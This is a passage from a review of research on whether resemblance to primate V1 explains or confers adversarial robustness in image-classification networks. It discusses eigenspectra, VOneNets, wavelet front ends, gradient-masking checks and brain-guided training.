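Nobody had checked whether macaque V1 follows the same law, so Kong and colleagues analysed the 166 neurons they also used to measure V1 predictivity. Noise adds variance to every component and would distort the spectrum, so they split the repeated presentations into two halves, found the components in one half, projected both halves onto them and multiplied the results. Noise that differs between the halves averages out, leaving the variance due to the images. The exponent was close to 1 and stayed above 1 when they used only some of the images. They caution that the exponent may not have converged, because they had 166 neurons instead of 10,000.

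For the networks, they used 2,816 ImageNet photographs at a time and fitted a line to the logarithms of the variances, from the 10th component to the 999th. All the spectra fell more slowly than V1's. Adversarial training raised the exponent α across the layers of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, and robust versions of other architectures generally had higher exponents than their conventional counterparts. But even the robust networks' exponents stayed well below 1. The exponent also fell at higher image resolutions, as expected if it depends on how much fine detail is available.

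Across all 40 networks, the eigenspectrum exponent α had a correlation of 0.362 with adversarial accuracy (p = 0.022). When ridge regression chose the layer for each network, the correlation was 0.159 (p = 0.327). With so few networks, the 95% intervals are wide (0.06 to 0.61 and −0.16 to 0.45), so the two values are compatible. Either way, α predicts robustness poorly across architectures, even though it rises with robustness within one. Differences in architecture apparently change α for reasons unrelated to robustness.

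This limits how much of the correlation between V1 predictivity and robustness the exponent can explain. If α were the only common cause, that correlation would equal the product of α's correlations with each. Even if α correlated perfectly with V1 predictivity, the product would be only 0.362, less than half of the observed 0.772. Measurement error could raise this limit, as it could for spatial frequency, but here the error would have to be severe to account for the observed correlation.

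A steeper spectrum may not make networks better at predicting V1 either. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* found that networks that spread their variance over more dimensions predicted most visual areas better, but not monkey V1. The paper suggests that the networks that best match V1 may have lower dimensionality than those that best match higher areas, which would fit the common-cause account. But it also points out that the V1 data used simple synthesised textures, which may not need a high-dimensional code, so the images could explain the exception.

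The shape of the V1 eigenspectrum, the target for these comparisons, has become less certain. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) finds that two exponents describe mouse V1 better than one, with the variance of later components falling faster than the original analysis implied. If macaque V1 is similar, V1 and networks differ more in fine detail than a single exponent suggests, and a comparison based on one slope from the 10th component onwards may miss the part of the spectrum where they differ most.

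### Imposing a 1/n spectrum

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested the theory by forcing networks to have a spectrum with α = 1. They added a penalty to the training loss for each hidden layer they wanted to control:

R = (β/N) Σ [ (λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1) ], for n from 10 to N.

Here N is the number of units, λₙ the actual variance along component n, and γₙ the target, which falls as 1/n from the actual variance of the 10th component. The first term penalises any departure from the target, and the second adds a penalty where the variance exceeds it. The strength β was 1, 2 or 5, and the main results show the best of the three.

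The networks classified MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and 40-step PGD. Each result combines three training runs, and none of the networks trained on adversarial images.

| Network | Layers with the penalty | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 2,000 units | the hidden layer | clear improvement |
| Three hidden layers of 1,000 units | last | none |
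| Three hidden layers of 1,000 units | all | improvement |
| Two convolutional layers and one of 1,000 units | last | improvement |
| Two convolutional layers and one of 1,000 units | all | about the same improvement as with the last alone |

Nassar and colleagues also whitened the second hidden layer of a three-layer network, giving every component the same variance (α = 0), and the network became less robust. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, so it amplifies components that hardly varied before to match the rest, along with any perturbation in them. A penalty on the last layer restored the 1/n tail of that layer's spectrum but not the network's robustness, so the final spectrum cannot make up for a fragile layer before it.

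The experiment is the best evidence that the spectrum has some causal influence, but its support for the proposed explanation is limited. In the one-layer network, the penalty spread the variance over many more dimensions than conventional training did. The ImageNet networks' variances already fall too slowly, and an improvement from spreading variance out is weak evidence that concentrating it would help them. Nassar and colleagues also set the exponent α to 1 on the assumption that digits vary in very many dimensions. If the true number were 10, the theory would require α to be above 1.2.

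A network can be robust without a 1/n spectrum, which weakens the case that this spectrum is what makes networks robust. Networks with a direct penalty on the gradient of the loss were more robust than those with the spectral penalty, but their spectra did not follow 1/n. Both attacks also depend on gradients, so the experiment cannot rule out that the spectral penalty masked some gradients, particularly in the one-layer network, whose sigmoid units have almost flat responses at the extremes. A gradient-free attack would settle whether it did.

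### Prediction when the cause lies elsewhere

Spatial frequency is a more plausible common cause than the eigenspectrum. It correlates with both V1 predictivity and robustness, and imposing a low-frequency bias has at least a small effect. It probably accounts for part of the correlation between V1 predictivity and robustness, and an imprecise score may be hiding a larger contribution. The eigenspectrum exponent α rises with adversarial training but predicts little across architectures, so it looks more like a consequence of becoming robust than a major reason for the correlation. Shao and colleagues take a similar view of spatial frequency, that it changes as networks learn more human-like representations. They suggest looking instead at how a network arranges its responses to different categories, especially how compact and easily separable the categories are.

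V1 similarity could still help predict adversarial vulnerability even if a common cause fully explained the link between them, because a V1 score could indicate that cause. In the networks that Kong and colleagues tested, the V1 score was a better indicator than their spatial-frequency score. Adding the spatial-frequency score to V1 predictivity raises the explained variance in adversarial accuracy only from 59.6% to 59.8%, or from 48% to 56% with ridge regression.

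If a common cause explains the correlation between V1 similarity and robustness, the prediction may be less reliable for a new kind of network. Among public networks, a high V1 score usually comes with adversarial training and coarser filters. A designer who raised the score in another way, for example by matching the orientations that V1 cells prefer, might not make the network more robust. This would matter little in practice for predicting robustness, since anyone who can record a network's activations can usually also attack it and measure its robustness directly. It would matter more to anyone using the correlation as a hint about how to build robust networks.

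## Building a model of V1 into the network

Public networks differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show whether resemblance to V1 protects a network. So after finding their correlation, Dapello and colleagues ran an experiment. They built a network called a VOneNet by replacing the first block of a standard network with a fixed model of V1, the VOneBlock, and training the rest on ImageNet as usual, without adversarial images. If V1-like processing makes networks robust, a VOneNet should withstand attacks better than the original network, and it should lose that advantage as its first block becomes less like V1.

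### The VOneBlock

The block has 512 channels. Half of them imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells. Each channel slides one Gabor filter over the red, green or blue values of the image and produces a 56 × 56 map, the same size as the output of the block it replaces. The filter is

G(x, y) = (1 / 2πσₓσᵧ) · exp(−½(u²/σₓ² + v²/σᵧ²)) · cos(2πfu + φ),

where u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ are the coordinates across and along the stripes. The cosine draws stripes with spatial frequency f and phase φ at orientation θ, and the exponential fades them out towards the edges. The widths are σₓ = nₓ/f and σᵧ = nᵧ/f, so nₓ and nᵧ give the size of the receptive field in cycles.

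The researchers drew the filters' orientations, frequencies and receptive field sizes at random from published measurements of macaque V1 cells. These values stay fixed during training. The filters are 25 pixels wide, compared with 7 in the first layer of ResNet50, so they can hold much coarser stripes. The finest stripes have 5.6 cycles per degree.

If s(φ) is the filter's output at one position, the two types of cell respond with

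simple cell: R = max(0, s(φ))

complex cell: R = √( (s(φ)² + s(φ + π/2)²) / 2 ).

The block then adds noise whose variance equals the response:

R′ = R + √R · z,

where z is a new random number from a standard normal distribution for every unit and every image. For the noise to have a realistic size, the block first rescales its responses to match V1 spike counts. In 25 milliseconds, the average V1 neuron fires 0.324 spikes in response to a stimulus and 0.073 without one. For a unit with the average response, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324 = 0.57, which is nearly twice the response itself. A single unit is therefore very unreliable, and the later layers have to combine many of them.

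Real spike counts are whole numbers, but the researchers used continuous noise. Rounding to whole numbers would have masked the gradients.

After the noise is added, a trained layer compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network takes as input. The noise stays on after training, so a VOneNet can give slightly different scores each time it processes the same image.

### Accuracy under attack

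| Network | Unmodified images | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet50 with the VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The white-box column averages results for PGD attacks at the three weak size limits used in the correlation and at three limits four times as large. The corruptions are 15 ordinary kinds of image damage, such as blur, fog and random noise.

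The V1 model protects the network against these attacks almost as well as adversarial training does, and it lowers accuracy on unmodified images by 3.9 points, compared with 13.2 for adversarial training. Dapello and colleagues also found large gains when they built VOneNets from AlexNet and from CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system.

The near tie with adversarial training holds only for small perturbations. At an L∞ limit of 1/255, the VOneNet version of ResNet50 classifies 30.3% of images correctly, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary version. In general, it matches the ordinary version's accuracy under perturbations about four times as large. At 4/255 it does little better than guessing, whereas the robust networks in the RobustBench catalogue still classify almost half of the images correctly. The VOneBlock is a much weaker defence than adversarial training,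 but this matters less for the question of cause, because the rise from 0.8% to 30.3% still needs an explanation.

Extra channels cannot explain the gain in robustness. The first block of ResNet50 has only 64 channels, but when the researchers varied the number in the VOneBlock from 64 to 1,024, the networks with 64 and 128 were the most robust.

### Removing parts of the block

To find out what did account for it, Dapello and colleagues changed one part of the VOneBlock at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the full VOneNet. The ± values are standard deviations across three training runs.

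| Change to the block | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Unmodified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn uniformly, not from V1 data | +0.4 ± 0.8 | −1.1 ± 0.3 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 ± 0.3 | +1.9 ± 0.4 | −4.7 ± 0.2 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 ± 1.1 | −0.7 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.3 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 ± 1.1 | +0.6 ± 0.4 | +0.8 ± 0.3 |
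| No simple cells | −2.0 ± 1.1 | −4.8 ± 0.5 | −2.1 ± 0.3 |
| No noise | −30.6 ± 0.4 | +1.5 ± 0.5 | +2.6 ± 0.1 |

The VOneBlock raised white-box accuracy by 34.7 percentage points, but removing its noise eliminated 30.6 points of that gain. Without the noise, average accuracy fell from 63.8% to 38.0% at the three smaller perturbation limits and from 38.3% to 3.1% at the larger ones.

Yet the V1 explained variance is very similar with and without noise, as Dapello and colleagues acknowledge. At about 37.5%, it is in the middle of the range for adversarially trained networks, which lost hardly any accuracy to the weak attacks. The noise-free network's accuracy under those attacks was 38.0%, much closer to that of ordinary ResNet50, which is at most 32.8% at the weak limits (twice its average over all six limits). If explained variance determined robustness, the noise-free network should have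 done about as well as the adversarially trained ones.

The score doesn't reflect the noise because it measures how well a network predicts a neuron's average response over 20 presentations. A network's score doesn't rise if its responses vary between presentations as a neuron's do. One could therefore argue that the noisy block resembles V1 more closely in a way that explained variance doesn't measure. This would support the claim that resembling V1 protects a network only if the noise has to be like that of V1 neurons to work, and it would not show that higher explained variance causes the protection.

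The result with uniform filter settings also fits poorly with the idea that a closer match to V1 gives more robustness. Each setting stays within the biological range, but the distributions found in V1 are lost, and white-box accuracy did not measurably change. This evidence is weaker because Dapello and colleagues did not report the variant's explained variance, so it is unclear how much similarity it lost. Filter settings can affect explained variance, as the lower score with those of Cadena and colleagues showed.

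According to the common-cause claim, robust networks and V1 both make little use of fine detail, so the frequency variant without filters above 2 cycles per degree should have been more robust than the full model. Instead, it was less accurate both on unmodified images and under attack, and the second accuracy remained about 71% of the first. The full VOneBlock already leaves out the finest detail in the image, however, so this comparison tests only whether removing more detail helps.

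### Noise alone and noise switched off

Removing the noise hurt performance so much that noise alone might explain most of the gain. To test this, Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50. They compared the networks on the average of white-box and corruption accuracy, which the full VOneBlock raises by 18 points, from 27.6% to 45.6%. The V1 filters without noise add about 3.5 points, and noise without the filters adds less than 9. These add up to less than 12.5 points, so at least 5.5 points of the gain depend on having both.

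This comparison may understate the effect of noise alone. The variance of the noise equals the response, so quadrupling the response only doubles the noise's standard deviation. The ordinary ResNet50 can therefore make the noise less disruptive by learning larger responses in its first block, which the VOneBlock cannot do because its filters are fixed. A fairer control would add the noise to fixed filters that do not resemble V1.

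Dapello and colleagues also trained a VOneNet with noise and then switched the noise off, both for the attack and for classification. The network kept more than half of its gain in white-box accuracy (70%, according to their reply to the reviewers). An attacker can calculate exact gradients for this network, so randomness during the attack cannot be protecting it. The researchers conclude that noise during training forces the later layers to learn more robust representations.

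The same experiment most clearly separates V1 similarity from robustness. One network was trained with noise that was later switched off, and another never had noise. Their first blocks are identical apart from the random draw of filters, so those blocks have the same V1 explained variance. If the 70% figure is right, white-box accuracy is roughly 41% for the network trained with noise and 20.5% for the other. The difference must come from layers after the V1 model.

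Noise during training does not always have this effect. The ResNet50 trained on adversarially chosen noise and altered textures received the noise in its images, and its white-box accuracy was barely above that of ordinary ResNet50. Where the noise enters the network seems to matter, although the two networks also differ in the kind and amount of noise.

### How strong the attacks were

Noise makes a network harder to attack with PGD even if harmful perturbations are plentiful, because the gradient changes every time the attacker calculates it. The usual answer is to calculate it several times and take the mean:

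g = (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y, zᵢ), for i from 1 to k,

where zᵢ is the noise in the ith run. The random error in g shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of their main attacks, and passed these gradients through the VOneBlock all the way to the pixels. They then searched for stronger settings at an L∞ limit of 1/255:

| Network and attack | Accuracy |
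|---|---|
| VOneNet, one gradient per step | 36.4% |
| VOneNet, ten gradients per step | 30.3% |
| VOneNet, 128 gradients per step and the best step size (500 images) | 26.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 0.8% |

Extending the attack from 64 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by only another 0.5 points, and new starting points did not make the attack more effective. Accuracy fell to zero as the limit on perturbation size grew, as expected if the gradients are useful.

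The researchers also attacked the network with its noise turned off, using the Brendel and Bethge attack. This attack starts from an image that already fools the network and moves along the boundary between two classes to find the smallest perturbation that still fools it. The results were nearly identical to those of PGD, which makes it unlikely that misleading gradients close to the original image explain the robustness. But this attack also uses gradients, and the checks did not include a gradient-free method such as Square Attack.

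Hoak and colleagues left out all seven VOneNets available to them because AutoAttack would not run on them, which they attributed to "gradient alteration or masking". They think this suggests that earlier studies may have overestimated the robustness of VOneNets, and they repeat this in the published version of their study.

They are right that a defence needs testing with more than one kind of attack. But they excluded VOneNets without reporting any accuracy for them, so the exclusion does not show that VOneNets are vulnerable. An attack designed for networks with fixed outputs can fail on a noisy network for technical reasons, even if averaging over the noise would recover a useful gradient. Masked gradients also would not explain why all of AutoAttack failed to run, since one of its attacks, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients.

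AutoAttack has a version that averages gradients to handle noisy networks. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, ran it on networks with a VOneBlock, so such networks can be tested. For the original VOneNets, the simplest check would be to switch the noise off and run the standard version of AutoAttack. If accuracy stayed near 41%, that would confirm the most important part of the original claim, that training with noise makes the later layers more robust. Much lower accuracy would support Hoak and colleagues.

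The exclusion also affects the correlations, because it removed the networks whose designers had built in V1 similarity and left a sample in which high V1 scores mostly arise in other ways.

### Wavelets in place of V1 filters

Su and Kempe asked whether the first block needs measurements from monkeys at all. They replaced it with a scattering transform, a fixed calculation from signal processing. A wavelet is a small wave that fades out at its edges, and the transform uses copies of it at several scales and orientations. For an image x, wavelets ψ₁ and ψ₂, and a blurring filter φ, it computes

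S₀ = x ∗ φ

S₁ = |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

S₂ = | |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂ | ∗ φ,

where ∗ means sliding a filter over the image. The absolute value discards the exact position of the wave, and the blur makes the output change slowly as the image shifts. None of the filters is trained or based on neural recordings. The researchers add Gaussian noise of the same size to every unit, and the standard deviation of this noise is the only value they tuned.

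They tested both designs on CIFAR-10 in a small network of three convolutional layers, where they replaced the first layer. The attack was 20-step PGD, averaging ten gradients per step, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. This is the usual limit for CIFAR-10 but eight times the largest one that Dapello and colleagues used for their averages.

| First stage | Noise | Unmodified images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
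| VOneBlock | V1-like | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock | none | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Fixed random filters | V1-like | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, s.d. 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, s.d. 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets | none | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary layer, adversarial training | none | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

AutoAttack gives a much higher accuracy than PGD for the noisy networks, although it combines several attacks and should usually give a lower accuracy than a single PGD attack of the same size. PGD evidently found perturbations that AutoAttack missed, so the lower figure in each row of the table is the better estimate. Those figures are 26.2% for adversarial training, 24.8% for wavelets with noise and 9.5% for the VOneBlock. The discrepancy also matters for the dispute over VOneNets, because it shows that even an AutoAttack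 run that finishes can overestimate the robustness of a noisy network.

The wavelet network with the smaller amount of noise is the fairest comparison with the VOneBlock network, because the two are almost equally accurate on unmodified images. The wavelet network is still more than twice as accurate under PGD. This kind of robustness therefore does not require matching V1 filters, at least in a small network on small images.

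However, the wavelet stage and the VOneBlock have more in common than the paper's title suggests. Taking the absolute value of a wavelet's response is close to what the VOneBlock's complex cells do. Su and Kempe do not report how well the wavelets predict V1 responses, and the score might well be high. Their experiment is good evidence that precise biological settings are unnecessary, but weaker evidence about the broader idea that filters of this general kind help.

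Other differences favour the wavelets. They output 243 maps of 8 × 8 values, while the VOneBlock outputs 512 maps of 32 × 32. An attacker therefore has far fewer activations to disturb, and each one averages over a larger part of the image. Su and Kempe also tried several noise levels for the wavelets but left the V1-like noise at its default.

The fixed random filters provide the control that was missing from the original study. The network with these filters had V1-like noise and could not reduce the noise's effect by learning larger responses, but it had almost no robustness to PGD. This supports Dapello and colleagues' claim that noise needs suitable filters to be effective. Structured filters (Gabor filters or wavelets) did no better without noise.

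Su and Kempe also replaced the V1-like noise in the VOneBlock with Gaussian noise of constant size, and accuracy under PGD fell below 0.1%. They take this as a sign that the V1-like form of the noise matters. But the amount of noise changed as well. With their settings, V1-like noise on an activation a has a standard deviation of

√(0.35a + 0.07) / 0.35,

which is 0.76 for an activation of 0 and 1.85 for an activation of 1. The constant noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.35. To learn whether V1-like noise is special, researchers would have to compare it with other noise of the same average strength.

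### Biological filters and common corruptions

*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares a VOneBlock whose filter settings follow V1 data with one whose settings are spread uniformly over the same range. Both lack noise, and both feed into a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64×64-pixel images in 200 classes.

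| Network | Unmodified images | Common corruptions, average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 57.7% | 22.1% |
| With V1-like filter settings | 56.6% | 23.9% |
| With uniform filter settings | 55.7% | 21.8% |

The advantage of the V1-like settings is small, but they did better than the uniform ones on all 15 types of corruption. Barbulescu and colleagues attribute this to which filters have the most influence on the next layer. They estimate the influence of each kind of filter by multiplying the number of such filters by their average activation and by the average size of the weights that the next layer gives them. With uniform settings, fine filters with very small receptive fields have the most influence. V1 has few cells of that kind, and the network with V1-like settings relies on somewhat coarser filters with larger receptive fields.

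They tested no adversarial attacks, so "necessary" in the title can apply only to corruptions. This fits Dapello and colleagues' results on full-size ImageNet, where uniform settings lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points but made no measurable difference under white-box attack. Copying the distributions of V1 cells seems to help with corrupted images, but neither study gives evidence that it helps against adversarial attacks.

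Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a block that models the stages before V1. It imitates cells in the retina and the thalamus, which respond to the difference between light at the centre of their receptive field and light around it. It also adjusts for local brightness and, in one of its two pathways, for local contrast. The tests again used Tiny ImageNet and common corruptions, without adversarial attacks. The VOneBlock raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images by 10.3% in relative terms, the new block by 12.7% and the two together by 18.1%. For VGG16, the relative gains were 2.8%, 13.7% and 20.7%. The benefit of the V1 model alone evidently depends a good deal on the network it is attached to.

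### Other biological front ends under attack

Adversarial tests of related designs suggest that imitating parts of the visual system other than V1 can also help. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested networks that combined uneven sampling of the image, as in the retina, with filters at several scales, as in V1. In most tests, the networks used the same fixed transformation for each image, so noise at that stage cannot explain their robustness. They consistently resisted small perturbations better than ordinary networks but did no better against large ones, a pattern also seen in VOneNets.

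*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) tests a front end that does not model V1. The method, R-Blur, adds noise to an image, then blurs it and reduces its colour, both more strongly the further a pixel lies from a chosen point. This imitates the loss of detail and colour towards the edge of the visual field. Under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, R-Blur was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the VOneBlock. Adversarially trained networks were more robust than R-Blur to these attacks but less robust to severe image corruptions. R-Blur's advantage over the VOneBlock cannot be attributed to blur alone, because R-Blur also adds noise, but the result shows that a front end without V1's filters can outperform one that has them.

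A biological front end can also fail once the attacker takes it into account. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a filter based on gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells in the retina. When the researchers rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, the gain in robustness against PGD disappeared. They concluded that the filter had probably masked the gradients, and suggested that the brain may benefit in a similar way, since the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. That would not protect an artificial network, whose attacker can calculate gradients through every stage. VOneNets, by contrast, kept much of their robustness when Dapello and colleagues passed gradients through the entire VOneBlock.

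The most direct successor to the VOneNet is the EVNet, which Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) describe in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. It brings the combination of retina, thalamus and V1 to full-size ImageNet, this time with adversarial attacks. Each cell in the new first stage has a filter of the form

w(r) = exp(−r²/r_c²) − k · exp(−r²/r_s²),

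where r is the distance from the centre of the receptive field, r_c and r_s are the sizes of the centre and the surround, and k is the relative strength of the surround. The researchers tuned the stage to match six average properties of cells in the thalamus, such as their sensitivity to contrast. They did not tune it to predict V1 responses or to resist attacks.

The tests used 64-step PGD attacks, with L∞ limits from 1/1020 to 16/255, and included checks for gradient masking. The EVNet scored 9.3% higher than an ordinary ResNet50 across adversarial attacks, corruptions and changes of image style combined, so this figure does not measure resistance to attack alone.

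EVNets model early vision more completely than VOneNets and match V1 better on many measured properties of its cells, such as how light outside the receptive field suppresses their response, but they score lower on V1 predictivity. Piper and colleagues trained seven variants with parts removed or added and tested them for V1 similarity and robustness to the weaker attacks. Because the variants share their later architecture and training, comparing their V1 scores with their white-box accuracy would test the original correlation better than another comparison of unrelated public networks.

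## Training for brain similarity and training for robustness

A built-in model of V1 contains only what its designers know about V1. Researchers can also record the brain's responses to many images and train a network to reproduce them while it learns to classify. This may give the network useful properties that nobody has identified. If similarity to V1 protects a network, this training should make it harder to fool. Other researchers train a network to resist attacks and then check whether it matches the brain more closely.

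### Matching mouse V1

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) recorded from about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time in mice looking at greyscale photographs. Mice see less well than primates, but genetic tools allow researchers to record from this many of their neurons at once.

The network did not have to predict individual neurons. Instead, it had to find the same pairs of images similar as the mice's neurons did. For each image i, the researchers put all the neurons' responses into one list, gave reliable neurons more weight, subtracted the average response and scaled the list to length 1. Multiplying the lists for images i and j entry by entry and adding up the products gives their similarity Tᵢⱼ, which lies between −1 and 1. The network's activations give a similarity Sᵢⱼ in the same way. Training then minimises

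L = L_task + α · (arctanh Sᵢⱼ − arctanh Tᵢⱼ)²,

where L_task is the usual classification loss and α sets how much the match to the mouse counts. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so a given gap costs more there. A network similarity of 0.6 against a target of 0.2 adds 0.24 to the loss (before multiplying by α), while 0.9 against 0.5 adds 0.85.

Most images appeared only once, so the recorded similarities were very noisy. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses and used its predictions as the target. Since nobody knows which layer of a ResNet18 should correspond to V1, they calculated the similarity at five layers and learned the weight of each during training. Nearly all the weight usually went to a single layer in the first half of the network.

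They trained the networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, using PGD for the L∞ norm and an attack that follows the boundary between classes for L2. The table gives the median size of these perturbations, so a higher value means a more robust network.

| Similarity target | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
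| A layer of VGG-19 | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Training with the mouse target increased the perturbation needed to fool the network by 36% in L∞ and 44% in L2. But training with shuffled similarities, which no longer correspond to the images, still gave about half of that improvement, so only the other half can be due to what the mouse neurons encode.

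The VGG-19 target tests more directly whether V1 scores matter, because Li and colleagues chose the layer that Cadena and colleagues had found to predict macaque V1 best. Copying this layer helped no more than copying a meaningless target, which suggests that a high V1 score is not enough to protect a network. But the layer fails to account for almost half of the explainable variance in V1, and the useful part of V1's code could be in that half.

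All these gains are small compared with those from adversarial training. Li and colleagues report an L∞ figure of 0.029 for the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, more than eight times the figure for the mouse-trained network. They point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against attacks under the norm used in training, whereas their method does not target any norm.

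A supplementary test with more attacks and newer versions of the networks leaves some doubt about gradient masking. The paper's argument against masking is that attacks limited by the number of changed values (the L0 norm) worked equally well on all the networks, but the figure caption lists L0 among the norms for which the mouse target improved robustness. All the attacks also use gradients, so a gradient-free attack would be a better check.

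Li and colleagues found a larger benefit against random noise. At the highest noise level, the mouse-trained network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the ordinary network, and the benefit grew steadily with α. Training on the raw recordings instead of the predicted responses did not give the same benefit. This suggests that noise in the recordings can hide a benefit, so a failure to gain robustness from brain data is hard to interpret unless the data are clean.

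### Macaque recordings

Safarani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained networks to classify images and, at the same time, predict responses in macaque V1, where the original correlation was found. They also trained a model of the neurons and used it to generate responses to images the animals had never seen. The networks became more robust to common corruptions such as blur and noise. Safarani and colleagues compare them with a network trained on corrupted images, and Kong and colleagues also describe the result as robustness to corruptions. It is not evidence about adversarial attacks, because the two kinds of robustness can change in opposite directions. Removing the noise from the V1 model in VOneNets made them slightly better on corrupted images but far worse under attack.

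In 2022, Dapello, Kar and others trained networks to match recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) reports that the networks became more robust to adversarial attacks and behaved more like people. IT is at the far end of the visual pathway from V1, so this result supports the general idea of learning from the brain but is not evidence about V1 in particular.

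### Seven human visual areas

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared early and late visual areas in a single experiment. They used fMRI responses from V1, V2, V4 and four later regions (LO, VO, PHC and TO). For each area, they trained a ResNet18 to predict one person's responses to 8,859 photographs, then froze it. The frozen network could then estimate that person's responses in that area to any image.

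A second ResNet18 learned to classify images from 50 ImageNet classes. Besides its classification output, it had an extra output h(x) that had to match the predictor's response g(x):

L = L_task + α · ‖h(x) − g(x)‖².

After training, the researchers removed the extra output and attacked the classifier with PGD. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unmodified images.

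All seven brain-guided networks were more robust than the controls. Guidance from V1 and V2 improved robustness least, and by about the same amount. V4 improved it more, LO, VO and PHC more again, and TO the most. The order was the same under four other attacks, including AutoAttack, whose gradient-free component makes gradient masking a less likely explanation than in the mouse study. The order was also the same on CIFAR-100, though the gains were smaller, and in an image-captioning network. It was similar with data from three other people.

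The controls rule out several simple explanations, because none was more robust than a network without the extra output. One control network had targets from an untrained predictor with random weights. Two others had targets from the V1 or TO predictor, but for a different image from the one the network was classifying.

This seems to conflict with the mouse study, where a shuffled target gave half the benefit. The difference is probably due to how the targets were shuffled. If the target is the brain response to a new random image each time, the extra output can learn little more than the average response, and learning that hardly affects the network's features. A shuffled set of similarities still specifies roughly how similar the network's representations of images should be overall, which could usefully constrain the network.

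None of the controls used a target that was informative about the image but did not come from a brain. Responses in later visual areas carry a lot of information about which objects are present, so guidance from them may work partly as additional training in object recognition. Replacing the brain predictor with one trained to name the objects in the same photographs would test this. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that TO had the cleanest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor, which may be why it gave the best results. TO is sensitive to motion and is not an obvious first choice for recognising objects in photographs.

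The ranking may also understate what V1 can contribute. The extra output reads from the last layer before classification, whichever area provides the target. A network guided by V1 therefore has to keep V1-like information in that layer, where classification mainly needs information about objects, but it does not have to develop a V1-like early layer. In the mouse study, the layer was selected during training and was usually an early one. Attaching the V1 target to an early layer of the human-guided networks would make the comparison fairer.

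Even the improvement from human V1 may not come from V1's own filters. An fMRI signal develops over seconds, long enough for later areas to send feedback to V1, and Shao and colleagues say they cannot separate this feedback from V1's own processing. The mice saw each photograph for half a second, so feedback could have influenced their V1 responses too.

### What changes in a brain-guided network

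Shao and colleagues found that the loss of brain-guided networks rises less steeply around an image. They measured this by searching the neighbourhood of each image for the point with the steepest gradient. Networks guided by later areas generally had shallower slopes, in line with their robustness, although networks guided by V2 did slightly worse than those guided by V1.

Other methods can also make the loss smoother, so the researchers trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, which penalises large weights. They chose the amounts to give about the same range of smoothness as brain guidance. They then computed perturbations on an ordinary network and tried them on all the others. At equal smoothness, the brain-guided networks resisted these perturbations better. They also relied more on an object's shape and less on its texture, especially with guidance from later areas.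 Brain guidance therefore does more than smooth the loss. However, the perturbation test partly measures how much a network differs from the one used to compute the perturbations, and a network that differs more isn't necessarily harder to attack directly.

Guiding networks with data from later visual areas also shifts them towards low spatial frequencies and the frequency band that people use. But the experiments on spatial frequency showed that imposing these preferences without brain data is not enough to make a network robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* that doing so does not make the network's representations more like people's either.

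### Robust networks as models of V1

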